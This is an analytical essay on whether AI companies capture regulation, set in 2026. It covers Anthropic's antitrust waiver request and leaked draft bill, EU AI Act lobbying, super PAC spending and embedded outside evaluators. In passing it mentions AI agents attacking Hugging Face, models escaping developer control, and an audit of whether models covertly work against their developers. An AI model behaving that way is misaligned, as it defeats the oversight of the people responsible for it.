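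The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued more generally in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that safety rules for AI invite capture. Capture theory gives good reasons to agree with him, including the shortage of independent experts. Voters may also blame a politician who opposed a test if a disaster follows, but they will hardly notice if the test wastes money. A company could therefore propose a more expensive test than the danger justifies and meet little informed resistance. But vulnerability to capture is not evidence of capture in a given case, and an industry could use the same advantages to get a necessary test removed.

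### The request for an antitrust waiver

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for rules that would do more than require disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that a detailed law passed in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers, because nobody knew what form they would take. He thought the dangers were now clear enough to justify mandatory testing of models above a compute threshold. Under the proposal, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

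On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and called for a joint slowdown. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a more capable version of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July could cause catastrophic damage. Under his plan, companies would first admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

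The second step could violate the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Anthropic is free to delay a model on its own. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that if Anthropic and OpenAI promise each other to delay, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law on joint research would give them only partial protection. Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed variations of the plan within hours.

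A company might sincerely want an antitrust waiver to delay a release jointly with its rivals, because it would lose sales to them if it delayed alone. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust enforcement could also discourage joint safety tests and information sharing. But an agreement to delay could equally let two companies spend less on research while their customers waited for better products. Permission to share test results would carry much less of that risk than permission to agree on release dates.

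Sacks replied on 13 September in a post that Townhall (2026) reprinted. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He said their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission, so they should stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also said they already had a selfish reason for caution, because they could face enormous product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack.

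Sacks's argument is strong against anyone who says that companies cannot slow down without a new law, but it is weaker as evidence of an entry barrier. If Anthropic and OpenAI alone slowed down, their rivals would catch up. Townhall's earlier column put Meta's open models about four months behind, and three six-week delays would use up that lead. A pact between the leaders could still harm customers, but it would exclude smaller rivals only if it bound them too. Sacks raised this point when he objected to evaluators policing "competitors who aren't even at the frontier". He also said that the leaders' advantage was reportedly growing. If so, they would seem to need less protection. They would have a stronger motive to seek it if AI is, as Townhall describes it, one of America's most competitive industries.

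The request for an antitrust waiver drew opposition from across American politics. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that smaller technology companies were among those who asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest ones. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow down. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

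These opponents do not all want less regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure was making AI more dangerous, and thought that leaving a few unrestrained companies to race each other was likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when the company that was winning had suggested it.

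### The November essay and the 10²⁵ line

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a possible federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place evaluators inside every frontier company. The government could also hold back models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities. The most unusual proposal was to limit how quickly AI could be used to improve AI. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column very hostile to Anthropic, a significantly more capable new model would be barred from helping to build its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days.

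This plan's audits would burden small companies most, because the cost of an audit is largely fixed. The speed limit would mostly burden whichever company was ahead, provided that it applied only to models more capable than any earlier model. In that case, a company that was catching up could keep using its older models to build better ones.

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay partly met Sacks's challenge to slow down without waiting for permission. One critic quoted by Hot Air suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and then given a noble reason for the delay. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is true, but an evaluator with access to the company's internal plans might.

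In the essay, Amodei answered another criticism more directly. In September Townhall had found it suspicious that he asked for audits but did not mention product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and would therefore cost Anthropic more. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's new position that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability". Amodei also wrote that states should be free to go beyond federal law in most areas. Neither position would help Anthropic keep rivals out, and both could cost it money. Congress would have to put these positions into a statute before they bound anyone.

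Amodei wrote that the regulation Anthropic had supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Sacks replied the same day by pointing to a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is about 1 per cent of the roughly 10²⁷ operations used to train today's leading models, and a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his conclusion that smaller developers would face costs that richer companies could absorb more easily.

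At the prices assumed earlier, this is the difference between covering a company that spends $14 million on training and covering only those that spend more than a billion. Sacks's objection is therefore serious, but narrower than his talk of cartels suggests. In October he had written that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A revenue threshold like California's would address much of his concern. Anthropic had already agreed to revise the draft, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, attributes this to complaints from safety advocates that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

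There is also a safety argument for a low threshold. On this argument, a model that can help to make a biological weapon is a concern even if better models exist, whereas Sacks treats the frontier as a ranking, so the threshold should rise whenever the leading models grow. If developers need only a fifth as much computation each year for the same performance, as Ball's estimate implies, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2026 would match one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁶ in 2024, which is well above California's threshold. On this view, a start-up with a dangerous model should face the same tests as everyone else, even if it earns little. Lawmakers who accept the argument could still reduce the harm to competition by paying for small companies' tests.

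### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, which are the numbers set through training, so that others can run and alter the models on their own computers. These models put heavy pressure on the prices of companies that sell access to closed ones. Hot Air reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored within a point of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November, and that Chinese open-weight models can be up to 30 times cheaper than American alternatives. If large American developers wanted protection from any rivals, it would probably be from the developers of these models.

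A rule could hurt open-weight developers even if complying with it cost them almost nothing. Under a licensing system, a regulator can approve a closed model provisionally and order its developer to withdraw it if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A careful regulator would therefore demand more certainty before approving an open release, and might refuse to approve the open release of a model that it would have allowed a company to offer online. Amodei's June proposals contain a similar difficulty, because they would require developers of advanced models to protect their weights with strong security, which a developer cannot do while publishing them. Lawmakers could solve this by ending the duty once a developer has tested a model and decided to release its weights.

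Liability can also be harder for open-weight developers to pay. Suppose a company sells access to a closed model to a million people for $200 a year each, and expects to pay an average of $5 per user in damages, or 2.5 per cent of its revenue. Another company gives away an equally risky model that also has a million users. It faces the same $5 million in damages without any subscription revenue to pay them, and it cannot watch for misuse or stop users from removing the safeguards. Townhall presented liability as the fair alternative to audits because it grows with the harm a product does, but the harm from a free product can grow while its developer's revenue stays at zero.

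Much depends on the legal standard for liability. Amodei's November essay supports holding companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care, with each party paying according to its fault. A developer that had tested its model thoroughly might then owe nothing for harm a stranger caused with an altered copy. But it would be difficult for a court to decide whether publishing the weights of a very capable model was itself unreasonable. A ruling might take years, and the delay may deter investors.

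Existing laws mostly avoid these problems. SB 53 requires disclosure but does not forbid publishing model weights. The EU AI Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their model poses a systemic risk. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but legislators limited that duty to copies under the developer's control after open-source advocates objected. Drafters can therefore write safety rules that leave room for open models. Whether they should do so for the most capable models is a harder question. Developers cannot take back a model after publishing its weights, which makes them vulnerable to regulation but is also a reason for caution.

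American rules would give American incumbents little protection from Chinese models. A Hot Air column complains that Amodei's law would bind only American companies, and also that it would shield them from competition. But a law that slowed Anthropic and not Moonshot would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, unless the government also kept Chinese models out of the American market. The column expects the government to do that next. Evidence that a developer had lobbied for such a ban, especially on models that passed the same tests as its own, would considerably strengthen the claim of regulatory capture.

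### Who gains from an accusation of capture

The people who make these accusations often have a stake in the outcome too. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away and would have suffered under strict licensing. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and Sacks co-founded a venture capital firm. Anyone who discounts Amodei's arguments because Anthropic could profit from them should discount his opponents' for the same reason, although having a stake doesn't make those opponents wrong.

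Claiming regulatory capture can be especially useful to a large company that wants to avoid regulation. Suppose a testing law would cost such a company $300 million a year and exempt every start-up. The company would get little sympathy by complaining about its own costs, so it would do better to warn that a competitor had designed the law to crush small businesses. In Yandle's terms, the start-ups would be the Baptists, providing a public justification for a campaign that mainly benefits the large company.

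Amodei's November essay describes how a company could profit from safety rules without excluding rivals, a possibility critics also tend to overlook. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that competitors copied such practices after losing candidates to it. A reputation for caution can thus attract talented staff and perhaps customers, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to support safety laws even if they keep no start-ups out of the market. A company with this self-interested motive need not want rules that harm the public.

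Almost everyone in the dispute has mixed motives, so the terms each side will accept are better evidence of its aims than its explanations. Anthropic supported the California and New York laws, whose thresholds spare nearly all start-ups, which is evidence against the theory that it backs safety rules mainly to burden start-ups. Its draft with a 10²⁵ threshold supports that theory, at least until the revised text appears. If lawmakers offered to raise the threshold and add a revenue minimum, a company that wanted protection from newcomers would have reason to resist. Opponents who care mainly about start-ups would have reason to drop their objections, and any who kept objecting would have to explain which companies they were defending.

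## Are AI companies weakening the rules instead?

AI companies have asked governments for weaker rules many times, and some rules later became weaker. It is much harder to show that the requests caused the changes. Researchers have looked for evidence in interviews, news reports and written comments to government agencies. For a few laws, they can also compare what companies wanted with what lawmakers wrote.

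### Interviews and news reports

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 feared that industry influence would lead to weak AI rules or none at all. The 17 interviews were with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting was the most common answer, followed by advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, and academic capture in 10.

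Academic capture means influence over researchers who go on to inform policymakers. Universities rarely have enough computing power to study the largest models, so academics often depend on companies for it. A former congressional staffer pointed out that a company can also gain influence without changing anyone's mind, by funding teaching leave for academics who already agree with it or inviting them onto advisory boards. Officials would then hear the company's side of the argument more often than the other, even if every researcher were sincere.

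The same staffer said companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows all the statistics and can always produce more. A civil society group that objects to a policy as unfair may have little to say once the discussion turns to engineering.

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues warned that accusations of capture can be premature while lawmakers are still debating. Their counts show what a small group of well-informed people considered important, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. The interviewees could say little about enforcement because no American, British or EU authority was yet enforcing rules written for general-purpose AI.

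Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reached a more alarming conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, and urged policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from lobbying to sponsoring conferences, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They took 25 of the articles from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around four events: AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act.

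The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in ten of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but in only two of the 75 from Reuters. The first figure is probably too high, because people had shared those articles for their relevance to capture. The second is probably too low, because reporters seldom see what happens in private meetings. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

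Many of the 249 instances would also fail the two-part test of capture, which requires both a harmful policy and industry influence that caused it. One of the most common categories was "elusion of law", which includes breaking privacy or copyright law or interpreting it contentiously. A company that ignores a law may do great harm, but it has not changed the law or influenced the officials who wrote it. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often capture occurs or whether any mechanism affected a rule, so their total is best read as a count of reported behaviour that might contribute to capture.

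Their study has more evidence on how people justify lighter regulation. Almost half of the articles contained such a justification. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and complaints about red tape (15). In some articles, officials made the industry's arguments themselves, especially about competitiveness. Those officials might have learned the arguments from companies, but a minister worried about slow growth could easily arrive at them alone.

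### What companies put in writing

American agencies publish most of the written comments they receive on proposed rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments to examine one theory of capture, that companies overwhelm officials with technical information. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments and copies from mass campaigns. They then used a language model to extract every source these cited.

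Businesses cited fewer sources than most other commenters. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses relied mainly on websites, and when they cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet passed peer review. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses. Since these associations often represent the same businesses, companies may leave the detailed legal argument to them.

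These results are evidence against the theory that companies overwhelm agencies with technical material, which only one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had raised. They are weaker evidence about influence in general. A developer can describe its own model without citing anybody, or make its case in a meeting, and officials may give great weight to its description of the model because no one else could have supplied it. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether comments changed any rule, partly because many of the proposals have not yet led to a rule. They cite Alexander Love's research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

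Companies can also use safety research to argue against regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how they do this with tests of dangerous abilities. Companies present the tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, in which a developer promises to add certain protections if a model reaches a set level of ability. But when lawmakers propose binding rules, companies reply that the science of testing is too young. OpenAI called the science "nascent" in 2023. In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, Amodei used the same point to argue against legislating "too prescriptively, too early". Governments then pay for more research, which makes the voluntary tests look more scientific and gives lawmakers another reason to wait.

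AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let a federal institute test their models, while much of the technology industry was fighting the compulsory measures in SB 1047.

The companies' two positions may be consistent, because a rough test can give a developer good reason to take extra care and still be too unreliable for a court to use when imposing a fine. One way to judge a company's sincerity is to see whether its position changes as the science matures. Anthropic's did, since Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026. Yew and Judge want policymakers to examine a company's business incentives along with its technology, but they do not argue that safety techniques are ineffective.

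### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act mainly regulated particular uses of AI, such as recruitment, and placed no specific duties on companies that make general-purpose models. Google told the Commission that year that the law should exclude open-source software, according to Yew and Judge. The final act exempts free and open-source systems, except for high-risk uses.

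After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament voted for binding duties on the developers of the underlying models. Developers generally preferred rules for the businesses that use the models. Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave this preference as an example of how companies try to weaken regulation, along with efforts to widen the open-source exemption and raise the compute threshold for advanced models. They also cited a count in which 77 per cent of the meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry.

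*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a game between a developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's model for a particular purpose. It concludes that a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no standard.

A safety law could make a product less safe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer gives its model a safety level of 5, because a medical software company will then find it worthwhile to add another 3. A new law then requires the finished software to reach 6. The developer can now do much less and leave the software company to make up the difference, so the product ends up at 6 instead of 8. In the published model, suitable standards for both companies can improve both safety and performance. Real developers have other reasons to make models safe, including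 their reputations, so the effect may be smaller.

In November 2023, weeks before the negotiations ended, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. They proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. Cédric O, the French government's digital minister until 2022, was among those lobbying for Mistral, a French start-up founded that April. Birhane and colleagues describe him as a Mistral shareholder and adviser. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently brought up his case. O was known in government as a critic of the technology industry, but after joining Mistral he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from some of the act's requirements.

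The three governments did not get their way. The final act requires all developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and it adds stricter duties above the compute threshold. The companies failed to prevent these binding rules, but they won an exemption from some of the paperwork for developers of open models. This helped Mistral, which published the weights of several models.

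Mistral's lobbying is a plausible cause of the French position, but France also wanted a European competitor to the American companies and might have opposed strict rules anyway. Germany had a prominent developer, Aleph Alpha, but Italy had no company of similar standing and still sided with France and Germany, which suggests that lobbying by national start-ups was not the whole explanation. French government papers showing what officials thought about model regulation before Mistral existed would be better evidence.

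The act left many details to a Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote it after consulting about a thousand participants, including the developers. Birhane and colleagues say that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. The final version, published in July 2025, requires developers to assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It gives them more discretion over other risks, including those to fundamental rights.

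Industry had pressed for a shorter list of risks, so this looks like a success for lobbying. The experts may also have thought that risks such as discrimination depend mainly on how a business uses a model, and other parts of the act cover such uses. Meta still refused to sign the code, saying that it went beyond the act, although most other leading developers signed at least part of it.

That same month more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the act for two years. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began in August as planned. But in November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. Birhane and colleagues accuse it of uncritically adopting the industry's call to "simplify" the law.

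The Commission explained the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The standards were late, and enforcing a rule before anyone knows how to follow it would serve little purpose. But companies help write those standards, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that some might be deliberately slowing the work. If so, the industry helped create the reason for the delay. The standards committees' minutes and drafts could show whether companies held up the work or it was simply difficult.

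### The campaign to override state laws

The dispute in the United States has mostly been about whether the federal government should pre-empt state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years.

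Anthropic lobbied against that provision, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*. This angered White House officials, who complained that the company had also hired several people from the Biden administration. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal money from states that had them. A president cannot repeal a state's law, and California's SB 53 took effect a few weeks later, although Birhane and colleagues say the order banned state regulation. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for Congress to enact, which included pre-emption. Build American AI, the industry group whose leader argued for working closely with AI's builders, urged Congress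 to adopt the framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker*. By early December Congress had not enacted it.

The campaign has therefore so far failed to produce the law it sought. Companies had more success in New York. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Before signing it that December, the governor negotiated changes that cut the maximum to $3 million and brought the law much closer to California's. The technology industry had lobbied hard against the original version. But consistency with California also benefits the public, since a company can prepare one good set of reports more easily than two different ones.

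Supporters of pre-emption make the same point about the whole country. Albergotti counted 600 state AI bills in 2024, of which about 100 became law. A strong federal law could replace many of these laws without making anyone less safe. The 2025 proposal would have blocked the state laws without setting any federal safety standard to replace them, so this defence doesn't apply to it.

Officials may also have wanted pre-emption for their own reasons. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that since 2022 policymakers in many countries have come to believe removing safety rules will help them win an AI race. Abiri considers this a serious mistake, but a government can make a mistake without being captured. However, the belief may have come partly from industry, since Wei and colleagues' interviewees said companies regularly told policymakers that regulation would help China win.

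It would help to know whether officials held this view before companies began to promote it. This is especially hard to tell in the Trump administration, because David Sacks may have already shared the technology industry's outlook when he became the administration's AI adviser, in which case nobody needed to lobby him. Kwak's idea of cultural capture describes this kind of influence, but a president who appoints someone for their views is hardly being misled by those views.

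### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, said it wanted candidates who saw the need for a national framework, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its opponent, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports how much each side raised. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports how much they spent on the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York.

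| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light regulation and a federal law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave about half |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

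Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to groups of this kind by September. Not all of this money went into campaigns. Anthropic barred one nonprofit in the Public First network from spending Anthropic's donations on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). According to Stan, AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

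Spending on AI lobbying is harder to total. American disclosure forms show how much a client spent on lobbying and which subjects its lobbyists discussed, but not how much it spent on each. A large company's figure therefore combines AI with taxes, trade and other subjects. The number of companies lobbying on AI is easier to count, and Yew and Judge report that it more than doubled between 2022 and 2024.

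The election spending produced few visible victories. Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, lost his primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

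Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to close general-election races. Observers he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where a donation has little effect on who wins.

Election results are a poor measure of influence, though. A candidate in a safe seat may be grateful for the money and will almost certainly be in Congress to return the favour. The $8.1 million campaign against Bores may also have discouraged legislators who were never targeted. Saurav Ghosh of Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News that the spending would "pay off once the new Congress takes office", which happens in January 2027. If the money changed minds, members who received it or saw it used against a colleague should shift further towards the donors'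 position than similar members who did neither. Counting their votes would not be enough to show this, because the networks chose many candidates who already agreed with them.

Public First's donors were also trying to influence policy, and in the Bores race they outspent the other side. Donors who campaign for stronger rules are not attempting the kind of capture that weakens rules, but they could still be seeking rules that suit them.

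### The bill Anthropic circulated

Anthropic opposed pre-emption in 2025, so its own draft bill came as a surprise. Politico published the text, which the company had been showing privately to congressional offices, on 16 October 2026. The bill would have required frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and submit to outside evaluation. In return, it would have overridden state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

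The bill also limited the government's power to stop a dangerous model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model.

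The figures of $1 billion and 50 people came from SB 53, where California uses them to define the catastrophic risks that developers must assess and report. In Anthropic's draft, they set the level of danger below which the government could not block a model. A high figure in a reporting law saves companies some paperwork, but in a blocking law it could force officials to leave a model on sale even if they had good evidence that it would help criminals steal $500 million.

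Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced in the House that summer. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the House bill would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, and that senators from both parties had drafted their own bill. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called Anthropic's version "astonishingly bad". Mowshowitz, who usually supports strong safety rules, wrote in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company seemed more worried about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

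Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and saying that other frontier developers had not offered as much. He agreed that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two important respects: the government's authority to write further rules and its power to order an emergency shutdown. But he noted that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse those powers.

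Anthropic had reason to worry about this. The Pentagon had banned its products in February, and in June the Commerce Department forced it to suspend its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. After that, it might want a judge involved even if it sincerely supported strict regulation. A judge would also protect the public from a government that used safety powers to punish critics or reward friends. But requiring a judge would delay action against a dangerous model, and Anthropic would benefit from the delay if the model was its own.

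Congress could test which motive matters more by offering a compromise. For example, the government could suspend a model immediately but would have to justify the decision to a judge within a week. This would address most of the risk of abuse without leaving a dangerous model in use during the court review. If Anthropic accepted this, its fear of political misuse would look like the main reason for the draft. If it still insisted on a judge's approval in advance, Mowshowitz's explanation would become more convincing.

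The pre-emption clause is harder to defend. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law", so the draft fit this position only if the new federal law would be strong. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, replied to the critics on 18 October. Mowshowitz quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that any pre-emption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress would not support a bill without pre-emption, which suggests that Anthropic included the clause partly to win votes.

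Cimino also promised to reconsider the thresholds for blocking a model and to propose ways to stop developers choosing the most lenient evaluator, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики*, 2026). Amodei's November essay argued more strongly for state laws. Until Anthropic publishes a new text, nobody can check whether the bill it now wants matches those statements.

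Congress has not passed the draft, so it cannot be an example of capture. But it is unusually good evidence of what a company requests in private, which outsiders can seldom compare with its public position. Cimino said that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz answered that when a company circulates a bill, it is asking for what the bill contains. Congressional staff could reasonably have concluded the same, and told their members that even the developer best known for supporting regulation would accept weaker powers than the House bill offered. Anthropic did not promise to revise the draft until two days after Politico published it.

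## Can outside evaluators be independent of the companies they check?

Anthropic's draft bill, like most plans for overseeing frontier AI, relies on outside evaluators, separate organisations that test or audit a company's models. Governments need them because few officials could do the work. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) reports that the nonprofit METR announced $71 million in new funding over six months of 2026. That is seven times what Congress gave the Commerce Department's testing centre for the whole year. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has still struggled to hire enough researchers. Competition for the few qualified people will grow because six large companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December.

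A good evaluator can tell the public things that only the company knew. But if the evaluator defers to the company, the public may be worse off than with no evaluator at all, because legislators who believe somebody is already checking have less reason to pay for their own inspectors.

### From selection to renewal

A company can influence an evaluation without falsifying anything, usually starting with its choice of evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers. A company that does this can pass over a strict evaluator without giving a reason.

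Anthropic also pays one of its evaluators. On 18 September 2026 it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* confirms that Anthropic is funding this work directly for now, and that it wants government or pooled money to take over eventually. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The American Conservative seems to have misread this as a $1 billion payment to Accenture.

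The evaluation fee may matter less than the evaluator's other business with the company. Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year, so it could afford to lose one evaluation contract. But it already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Under a partnership that Anthropic announced in December 2025, about 30,000 Accenture staff were to train on Claude. A report that put businesses off Claude would hurt Accenture's sales.

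On the day of the Accenture announcement, an association of evaluators published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. According to AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), evaluators inside a company should have no other significant business with it. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. It may also fail Anthropic's own test, because *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that depend on the company financially or operationally.

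An evaluator's access limits what it can learn. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders access like an employee's, but the agreements they announced that autumn differ considerably. Reuters describes Anthropic's terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz) and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News) describe OpenAI's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
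|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | A separate set of agreed questions for each assessor |
| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo may speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved; no assessor can read internal Slack messages |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | For Apollo, anything outside the agreed scope, and some material for technical, security or commercial reasons |
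| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

OpenAI's four assessors have different tasks. Apollo Research, a safety lab, will send six people for four months to examine whether models work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

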